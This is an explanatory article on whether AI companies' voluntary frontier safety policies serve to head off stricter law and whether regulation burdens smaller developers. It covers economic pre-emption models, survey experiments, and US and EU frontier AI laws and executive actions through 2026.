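# Company self-regulation or government rules for frontier AI: the pre-emption argument and the burden on smaller developers

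## Voluntary commitments, binding rules and the two meanings of pre-emption

Frontier AI regulation is the body of promises, standards and laws that limit how companies build and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their own safety policies. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws that cover much of the same ground, and members of Congress have proposed a national one. Two arguments recur in the dispute over whether the companies' policies are enough. Some critics hold that companies adopt safety policies to head off stricter law. Others hold that law, even when it exempts small firms, burdens startups, academics and open research most, and so protects the largest companies.

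### Frontier models and frontier safety policies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition shifts as the technology improves, so lawmakers have looked for something they can measure, and most have settled on the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and running continuously, would need nearly four months to reach that total. People also use the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures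 speed.

Few models are known to be that large. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above 10^26 in May 2026 and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch can list only models whose computation it can estimate, so the true number is probably higher.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published document saying which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed in December 2025. In most of them, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises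 that if a model has it, stronger protections will be in place before the company goes further. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is a model's ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

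METR sorts the contents of the policies into nine elements.

| Element | What the company undertakes to do | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the capabilities that call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Model weight security | Guard the trained parameters against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limit misuse of a model's dangerous capabilities | 12 |
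| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold back a model if protections are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop building a model if protections are not ready | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Test hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Fix when the tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal or outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
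| Updating | Revise the policy from time to time | 12 |

A count like this records only whether an element is present, not how strong it is. xAI's policy, which METR credits with capability thresholds, describes measures that the company "may utilize". NVIDIA and Cohere focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe. All twelve companies provide for revising their policies, while only eight describe conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The power to revise is important to the arguments below because it leaves a company free to change its own promises.

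### From promise to statute

Self-regulation, in the strict sense, means that a company sets, interprets and enforces its own limits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began that way in September 2023. No law required it, and no regulator could punish Anthropic for breaking it.

A company can also make its promise to a government. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they agreed to publish frontier safety policies. By December 2025, the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and METR counted twelve published policies. Governments can cite this public pledge, but it gives them no way to penalize a company that breaks it.

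Legislators can go further and make the company's own policy enforceable. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which is another name for a frontier safety policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The Illinois statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. It leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much and which mitigations to use. If the developer then fails to comply with its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The developer may still rewrite the framework,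 but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This design gives developers an incentive to promise less, because a framework with fewer commitments is harder to violate.

Direct government rules impose duties on companies regardless of what the companies have promised. The main example is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Companies keep some discretion because the Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice that they sign voluntarily. CSIS calls this arrangement co-regulatory. California's SB 1047 would have set a stricter rule, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement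 in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

Voluntary commitments and binding rules for frontier AI have much in common. CSIS compared nine texts (six state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a legislative proposal by Anthropic) and found the same four measures in all of them: keeping a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. A company that moved from the Seoul commitments to SB 53 would keep doing many of the same things. The differences are in who can change the commitments and what happens when a company breaks them. CSIS attributes the similarity to the fact that many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups helped draft the texts. The similarity alone doesn't show whether industry wrote its own law or governments adopted practices that had already proved workable.

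### Two meanings of pre-emption

In ordinary speech, to pre-empt something is to act before it happens. A company pre-empts legislation in this sense when it publishes a safety policy hoping legislators will see less need for a law.

In American law, however, "preemption" means the displacement of state law by federal law, and the word nearly always has this meaning in headlines about AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) concerns a draft House bill called the Great American AI Act. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the draft would have displaced only state laws on the development of AI models, for three years, apparently leaving states free to regulate their use. A year earlier, Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since December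 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The two meanings of pre-emption overlap in practice, which makes them easier to confuse. Large developers would rather face one rule than fifty, and Brookings notes that OpenAI and Google, while not opposing SB 53, stressed the need for a federal law that would prevent a patchwork. If such a law turned out weaker than the state laws it displaced, it would also spare companies stricter regulation, but through an act of Congress rather than a company's restraint. Evidence that companies want a federal law is therefore not evidence that they regulate themselves to avoid stricter rules. Below, "pre-emption" means a company's attempt to forestall stricter law by regulating itself, and "federal override" means a federal law that displaces state laws.

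### The two arguments

According to the pre-emption argument, a company facing a likely law can gain by publishing its own safety policy first. The policy may persuade legislators that the problem is already being dealt with. If they legislate anyway, they have a mild text to copy. In the meantime, the company controls the policy's wording. People who accept this argument conclude that a government should not treat voluntary policies as a reason not to pass binding rules.

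The burden argument is that rules weigh more heavily on smaller developers because some compliance costs, such as legal advice, documentation and audits, do not shrink with the size of the firm. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 20 percent for a startup with revenue of $10 million. Legislators try to avoid this result by setting thresholds below which a rule does not apply. Proponents of the argument answer that the costs still reach exempt firms, for instance when investors or customers come to expect the same paperwork from everyone. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors raised this concern about SB 53. Proponents conclude that regulation entrenches the companies it targets.

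The two arguments tend to come from opposing sides, but they are compatible. One is a claim about why companies regulate themselves, and the other is about who bears the cost when governments regulate. A large developer might prefer no law, accept one that copies its existing policy, and fear anything stricter. While it still hopes to avoid legislation, it has a reason to publish a policy and present it as sufficient. Once some law looks certain, it has a reason to support the version closest to its own practice, which adds little to its own costs but more to those of a rival that has no policy yet.

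Some of the evidence fits this account. According to Brookings, Anthropic endorsed the final version of SB 53 and noted that the requirements largely matched what it already did. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Both endorsements also fit a simpler explanation, that the companies thought the rules were sensible. Each law exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, so evidence is needed to establish whether it raises their costs at all. The two arguments conflict mainly in the remedies they suggest, since the pre-emption argument favours binding rules and the burden argument favours fewer of them. A government that believes both has to find out whether it can bind the largest developers without imposing costs on everyone else.

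### The rules in December 2026

The binding rules come from the European Union and three states. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes documentation and copyright duties on general-purpose models from 10^23 FLOP upwards. Its heaviest duties apply to models from 10^25 FLOP upwards and to smaller ones that the European AI Office designates. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, applies its framework duty only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according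 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026, is the first of the state laws to require annual independent audits. Its filing and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027 and its framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal government has no equivalent binding rules. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to models before release, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards, with duties that vary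 by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January, with Democrats in control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think a federal standard is possible under the new Congress, though they expect the state patchwork to persist. The administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*.

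## Why a company might restrain itself to avoid a law

The pre-emption argument predates the AI industry. Economists developed it largely to explain why some firms pollute less than the law allows, and Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned it into a mathematical model. In the model, people who want a law have to organise, raise money, hire experts and keep up pressure on legislators, perhaps for years, and they will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the campaign costs. A firm can therefore avoid the law by offering them only part of what the law would deliver, as long as the rest is not worth campaigning for.

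### The Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model

The model is a sequential game. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves, taking into account how the public is likely to respond. The public sees what they have done and decides whether entering politics is worth the effort. If it enters, the two sides contest how strict the law will be; otherwise, the voluntary restraint stands.

Economists already had a similar game in which an established firm tries to keep a newcomer out of its market. The firm can do this by making entry look unprofitable, for example by building so much capacity that the newcomer expects a price war. As Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) point out in an earlier version of the paper, a firm deters a political campaign differently, by making its opponent better off. If a factory owner installs cleaner equipment than the law requires, the neighbours have less to campaign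 for.

In a simplified version, a law is worth B to the public and the campaign to win it costs K, so a successful campaign leaves the public with B − K. If the firm has already made a pledge worth v to the public, which the law would replace, the public does at least as well by not campaigning whenever v ≥ B − K. The firm wants to offer the cheapest pledge that meets this condition, and it will offer one if doing so costs less than the law would. When K is larger than B, nobody would campaign, so the firm has no reason to offer anything. When K is close to zero, the pledge has to be worth nearly as much to the public as the law, so the firm is likely to save little. The firm gains most from pre-emption between these extremes, when a campaign would be worthwhile for the public but expensive.

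Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public and cost the firm 100, and the public would have to spend 30 on a campaign to win it. Campaigning would leave the public with a net gain of 20, so a pledge worth 20 or more to the public would persuade it not to campaign. If the firm makes a pledge that is worth 25 to the public and costs the firm 40, the public gains 25 instead of 20 and the firm saves 60.

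Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which self-regulation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps someone and harms no one. In a simplified version of the argument, the firm can decline to make a pledge and the public can campaign despite one, so a pledge that stops a campaign should leave neither side worse off. This holds only if the public judges the pledge correctly and the firm keeps it.

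The gains in the example are lopsided all the same. The two sides together are 65 better off, and 60 of that goes to the firm. A firm that knew the public's figures would trim its pledge to 20 and leave the public no better off than if it had campaigned. The comparison also assumes that a campaign was coming and would have succeeded. Compared with a world that has neither a campaign nor a pledge, the public is 25 better off and the firm 40 worse off, so the pledge costs more than it is worth. (So does the law.)

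A firm can reduce the pledge it needs to make by lobbying, since each unit that lobbying adds to the cost of the campaign for a law takes one unit off the pledge that will stop it. Doubt about whether the campaign will succeed also reduces the pledge needed. If the chance of success is only 80 percent, a pledge worth 12.5 is enough, because an 80 percent chance of gaining the other 37.5 is worth 30, which is what the campaign costs. A company that publishes a safety policy while lobbying against a safety bill may therefore be following a consistent strategy.

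The result also depends on what the government would have done otherwise. In *When Firms Self-Regulate*, a later model with one regulator and one firm, self-regulation improves social welfare if the regulator can only impose a mandatory rule, but reduces it if the regulator opts for a voluntary agreement with the firm. One possible reason is that a firm that moves first sets the amount itself. In the worked example, the firm would pay up to 100 to avoid the law, so a regulator able to bargain might have got more than 25 for the public.

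Maxwell and colleagues checked part of their theory against data on releases of toxic chemicals. Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that a larger membership makes a campaign more likely. They found that firms cut toxic releases in response to rising membership. This supports the claim that firms respond to political threats but doesn't prove it, since areas with more conservationists may also have more demanding customers, more lawsuits and stricter enforcement of existing laws. The finding also doesn't show whether the cuts prevented any law from passing.

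### When the pledge is weak or temporary

Suppose the pledge is worth only 5 but the public believes it is worth 25. The public still doesn't campaign, so it gets 5 instead of the net 20 it could have had by campaigning. The firm saves at least 60, and probably more, since a weak pledge usually costs less to keep than a strong one. In this case, a firm may do better to spend money on making its pledge look good than on the pledge itself.

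Alternatively, the pledge may be worth 25 if the firm keeps it for the full ten years, but the firm can drop it. If the benefits and costs are spread evenly over that time, the law is worth 5 a year to the public and the pledge 2.5. After four years, a law for the remaining six would be worth 30, which is no more than the campaign costs, so the firm can abandon its pledge without reviving the campaign. By then the public has received 10 and the firm has paid 16. The firm could drop the pledge even sooner if campaigning had become harder, for instance because the activists had moved on to another issue or their main ally had left the legislature.

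| Outcome | Public's net gain | Firm's cost |
|---|---|---|
| The public campaigns and wins the law | 20 | 100 |
| The firm keeps a pledge worth 25 | 25 | 40 |
| The public overrates a pledge worth 5 | 5 | 40 or less |
| The firm drops a pledge worth 25 after four of ten years | 10 | 16 |

If the public foresaw that the firm would abandon its pledge, it would campaign for a law at the start, so a firm that means to keep its word has a reason to bind itself. Leaving after four years saves the firm 24, so any penalty above 24 would keep it to the pledge. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between AI developers who could choose to enter binding agreements to act safely, with sanctions for those who broke them. In all the short-term races they considered, such commitments led to socially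 beneficial outcomes, whether other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions. Someone other than the company has to impose them, because a self-regulating company can't credibly threaten to punish itself.

### Experiments on demand for law

The model also depends on how the public reacts, which researchers have tested with survey experiments. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran theirs on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental laws. The conservation society Audubon helped them reach the activists.

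Respondents first said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about ways companies might regulate themselves instead. These varied in how much each company promised (say, containers with 70 percent recycled content or only 30 percent) and in how many companies joined (for example, all or half). Respondents then rated the strict rule again. In all three groups, fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for it.

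In a summary for general readers, Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which the number of companies that took part in self-regulation mattered more than how much they promised. Supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases without self-regulation, 16 percent when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4 percent when it made an ambitious one. Programmes that only some of the companies joined made little difference. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" (greenwashing means exaggerating one's environmental merits) and sees this as a case for outside auditors who tell the public what companies are really doing.

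It is slightly unclear how many companies must take part for the effect to appear. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) wrote in the working paper that it appeared only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published version, they say that it was strongest when all of them did. The percentages come from simulations rather than real legislative fights, and people who have just read a short description of a programme may react differently from people who have followed an issue for years.

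Later work gives reason to doubt that the effect on ordinary voters is large. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) tested real corporate pledges in two randomized studies with more than 2,800 American participants. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste before giving their views on bottle-deposit laws. The promises had no statistically significant effect on support for these laws. They improved Coca-Cola's reputation but didn't make people more likely to follow the company's advice on whether to support the law.

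For the second study, Kim and colleagues chose the conditions most likely to produce an effect. They asked about insecticides that harm bees, an issue on which fewer people have fixed opinions and on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest reduction in support. Participants read about Walmart's voluntary efforts, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Reading about Walmart seems to have had two opposing effects. It made participants more inclined to think that somebody was already fixing the problem, and people who thought so were less supportive of a law. But it also made them less inclined to expect Walmart to oppose a law, and people who didn't expect opposition were more supportive. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that a corporate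 announcement could increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics.

A single company's pledge is a weak test of a theory about whole industries, so Kim and colleagues also repeated the industry-wide experiment. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, much less than the simulations had suggested. However, all the participants were members of the public, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies reveal little about whether voluntary efforts help firms to lobby regulators or persuade activists to target companies instead of laws. Activists and officials do much of the work included in the model's campaign cost, but among these experiments, only those of Malhotra and colleagues included them.

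*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) helps to explain why results differ so much. It describes an experiment with 1,564 people, built around a Swiss national referendum on how the country's firms should behave abroad. About 60 percent initially favoured state intervention. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially. This is what the model predicts, since people place little value on a pledge they don't believe.

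Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested on 2,112 Swiss adults whether critics can undo the effect of a weak pledge by exposing it. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary measures by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to sell more electric cars. A third read the same claims followed by a magazine-style article that accused the firms of greenwashing. The accusation damaged the firms' standing. The third group rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective, on a seven-point scale, than the first group did.

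The accusation hardly changed readers' support for regulation. Compared with people who had read only the firms' claims, those who also read the accusation were 0.16 points more favourable to mandatory reporting and no more favourable to direct regulation. This is partly because the firms' claims had not reduced average support by much, so there was little for the accusation to restore. The claims had reduced support among people on the political left, and the accusation did not raise their support above that of the group that read the neutral text. People who discover that they overrated a company's pledge may therefore think worse of the company without resuming the campaign for a law.

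### The free-rider problem

If a voluntary programme works only when nearly every company joins, each company has a reason to leave the effort to the others. Suppose ten identical firms share the costs in the worked example, so the law would cost each firm 10 and the pledge costs each 4. Every firm would rather have the pledge than the law. But a firm that stays out while the other nine join pays nothing and, if the programme still succeeds, also avoids the law. If enough firms stay out for this reason, the programme fails and all of them face the law.

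A firm is more tempted to stay out of the programme when its absence would do less to raise the chance of a law. Staying out saves the firm 4, but it loses 10 if the law passes as a result. It therefore does better by staying out if it thinks its absence would raise the chance of a law by less than 40 percentage points. Where the public loses faith in a programme as soon as one large company is missing, each firm knows that its absence could be decisive, so free-riding is risky.

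The same condition lets any large company make the programme fail, and some may want to. A firm that already meets the proposed legal standard has little to fear from the law, and one that expects the law to hurt its rivals more than itself may even welcome it. Pre-emption should therefore be harder than the example with ten identical firms suggests when firms differ widely in size, strategy or nationality. In AI, not all the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety policy by December 2025.

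But companies may have other reasons to join. *Engaging in voluntary environmental action can be rewarding for firms*, from the Swiss national research programme NRP 73, reports a survey by Kolcava, Scholderer and Bernauer of 6,726 people in Germany and the United States. The better a company's environmental record and the more ambitious its commitments, the more willing people were to support a political environment favourable to it. A company that expects such a reward for itself has a reason to act even if others don't.

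### Evidence on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety pledges make people less supportive of AI laws. The closest is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, some of which put governments in charge and some technology companies. They chose government authority about 3 percentage points more often, while the margin for proposals that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 points. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, people in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

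Respondents also rated self-regulation above the midpoint of the scale on average. It seems many people would tolerate it, which leaves companies some room to pre-empt a law. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to compare designs for regulation and didn't test how they would respond to news that companies had already acted.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and found that the positive ones lowered support for regulation. Reassurance can evidently shift opinion about AI rules, at least in the short run, but these messages were about the environment rather than catastrophic risk, and they were not company pledges. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that high trust in AI may reduce support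 for government intervention. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI.

Many Americans are suspicious of the regulations that AI companies propose. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 percent said these proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent said mainly to protect the public. In the model, such suspicious people will discount what a company offers, so it would have to promise more to keep them from campaigning. However, the poll asked about proposed regulations, and people may be less suspicious of a policy that a company has already adopted.

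### Motive and effect

A company may adopt a policy to avoid a law and fail, or it may prevent or weaken a law without meaning to. The data on toxic releases are evidence about motive, because they indicate how firms behave under threat, while the survey experiments measure how people respond to what firms do and so are evidence about effect.

In the model, the public weighs the value of the pledge against the cost of a campaign, regardless of the firm's reasons for making it. A safety policy that looks adequate will discourage a campaign equally well whether the company adopted it because its staff and customers expected it, because its founders feared an accident, or on a lobbyist's advice. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, accept that firms regulate themselves for various reasons and model one of them. They quote a technical director at an American appliance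 makers' association who believed that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". That belief doesn't show that the government would otherwise have acted. A policy designed to head off a law can also fail, or increase support for the law, as Walmart's efforts slightly did among the participants in Kim and colleagues' study.

A company's motives are therefore poor evidence of whether its policy has delayed legislation. They are more useful for predicting how long the policy will last. A company that acts only under threat of legislation can be expected to relax its policy when the threat recedes. One that fears an accident has a reason to keep its policy longer, though competitors may still push it to relax the policy. Observers will often find these cases hard to tell apart, because a company that weakens its policy can blame competition whatever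 its real reason. Showing that a policy delayed legislation requires evidence that a law had a real chance of passing, and that legislators or campaigners gave up on it or settled for less because the policy had satisfied them.

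## Whether AI companies' safety policies have forestalled regulation

AI companies' safety policies have forestalled regulation only if binding rules were a real threat, companies adopted the policies partly because of that threat, and the policies reduced demand for rules. Critics who think the public lost out must also show that the rules would have been better than the policies. Most of the disagreement is about whether the policies reduced demand, because several legislatures passed laws after the policies appeared.

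### How real the threat was

In Europe, the threat of regulation was real before any company had a frontier safety policy. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed at the end of 2023 to extend it to general-purpose models. In the United States, the most serious early threat came from California, where both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but within two years three states had laws on frontier AI.

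The threat of regulation from Congress was much weaker. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that members had introduced many AI bills but enacted few. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* still described a legislature without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. By Maxwell and colleagues' model, a federal law was already so hard to win that companies had little reason to make promises to avoid one.

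Presidents, however, can act without Congress. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his administration later intervened more forcefully, putting export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen security. AI companies therefore had good reason to cooperate with the federal government in 2026, whether or not they expected Congress to pass a law.

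### Why the companies acted

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies use safety work to influence the law. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that the designers of file-sharing software were reducing the burden copyright law placed on them. A company can reduce such a burden by designing its technology so that existing law doesn't apply to it, or by influencing future law. Yew and Judge think safety evaluations now help companies do the latter.

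They describe a self-reinforcing argument. A company says its evaluations are rigorous enough to detect when a model becomes dangerous, so a voluntary policy based on them deserves trust. It also says the science of evaluation is young, so legislators should support research before writing detailed requirements. That research gives the evaluations more authority, which strengthens the case for relying on the voluntary policy. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that practices for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that public effort should go into maturing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in response to SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

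Both halves of the argument can be true, since a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unsettled to write into a statute. Yew and Judge argue that safety work can reduce regulation whatever else it does. They don't claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies are necessarily insincere.

Companies with similar safety policies took different positions in their letters on SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It would hardly have written that if it wanted its own policy to take the place of a law. Anthropic did, however, help bring the bill closer to its own practice, as one would expect of a company that thinks some law is coming.

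OpenAI made a more explicit offer in March 2025, in a submission responding to the White House's call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company proposed a voluntary partnership between AI developers and the federal government, and relief from state AI laws. This is close to the bargain described in the pre-emption argument, in which companies cooperate in return for less regulation. But OpenAI had already published its first safety policy in December 2023, so the submission is better evidence of how the company used its cooperative stance than of why it adopted the policy.

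According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Google DeepMind updated its policy around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published their own around the same time. The threat of American regulation had just receded, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had revoked Biden's order. If fear of American law had been the main motive, companies should have been losing interest in such policies. They were more probably meeting a deadline, because the Seoul commitments called for publication by the Paris summit. They also had European regulation to consider. The AI Act was already in force, so they could no longer prevent it, but officials and experts were still drafting the code of practice that would fill in its details.

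### What followed the early commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Three months later, President Biden issued an executive order that made some reporting compulsory, which is not what one would expect if voluntary promises reduced governments' demand for rules. The commitments may have made Congress less eager to act, but Congress had no frontier AI bill close to passing that they could have stopped.

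The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Signatories agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Three months later, California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, used the promises to argue for it, saying that it required large developers to do only what they had already committed to doing. A voluntary pledge can thus make a law easier to defend, since a company that has promised to do something can't easily call it impossible.

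Newsom's veto is the case in which safety policies are most likely to have forestalled regulation. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI systems were developing. He did not cite the companies' safety policies as a reason not to legislate, and he said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His request for better evidence resembles the argument that Yew and Judge describe. But companies, investors and several members of Congress had lobbied against the bill, partly because of its possible effects on open models. If industry pressure caused the veto, it could have done so without self-regulation.

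### The order of June 2026

The episode that most resembles a retreat from regulation began in May 2026. Some administration officials had publicly compared their plans for overseeing advanced models to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. The White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an AI executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by technology figures. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says the campaigners included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

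On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence agency, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the section containing the framework authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

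The May draft contained the same bar on licensing as the final order, as Lennett notes, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts nearly identical. The main change was to the length of the review, which fell from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The companies' overnight campaign therefore shortened a review that was already voluntary. Industry pressure may have led officials to drop licensing before the May draft, but comparing the two texts can't show whether it did.

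BGR suggests that the fight over this voluntary procedure was so intense because people in the industry feared it would later become mandatory. Those who feared this expected voluntary measures to make binding rules more likely, which is the opposite of the pre-emption argument.

Another reason Trump gave for withdrawing the draft was that he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many policymakers since 2022 have come to believe that giving up safety rules will bring security through technological dominance, and that this belief is a dangerous mistake. If governments hold back from regulating mainly because they want technological dominance, they would probably do so even if no company had a safety policy.

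### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with a group that included those companies, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini reports that several smaller companies also attended, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented the framework.

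All known details of the framework come from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, although the same source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The models stay in high-security environments during the review, and even the developer's employees may have limited access.

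Smaller and open-source developers feared that a few dominant companies were shaping American rules in private, and that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had apparently approved. Developers of open-weight models couldn't tell whether they were allowed to submit them. Exclusion might also help these developers, since they would face fewer obstacles while catching up. But excluding open-weight models leaves out the ones that worry Washington most, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release theirs with open weights.

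These complaints closely resemble the burden argument, except that no law was involved. A voluntary scheme can also favour large companies if they help to write it and participation gives them a mark of approval. Publishing the framework would at least let smaller developers see what they were missing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the secrecy on public-interest grounds, writing in an X post that Forlini cited that the country couldn't regulate such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules.

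### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

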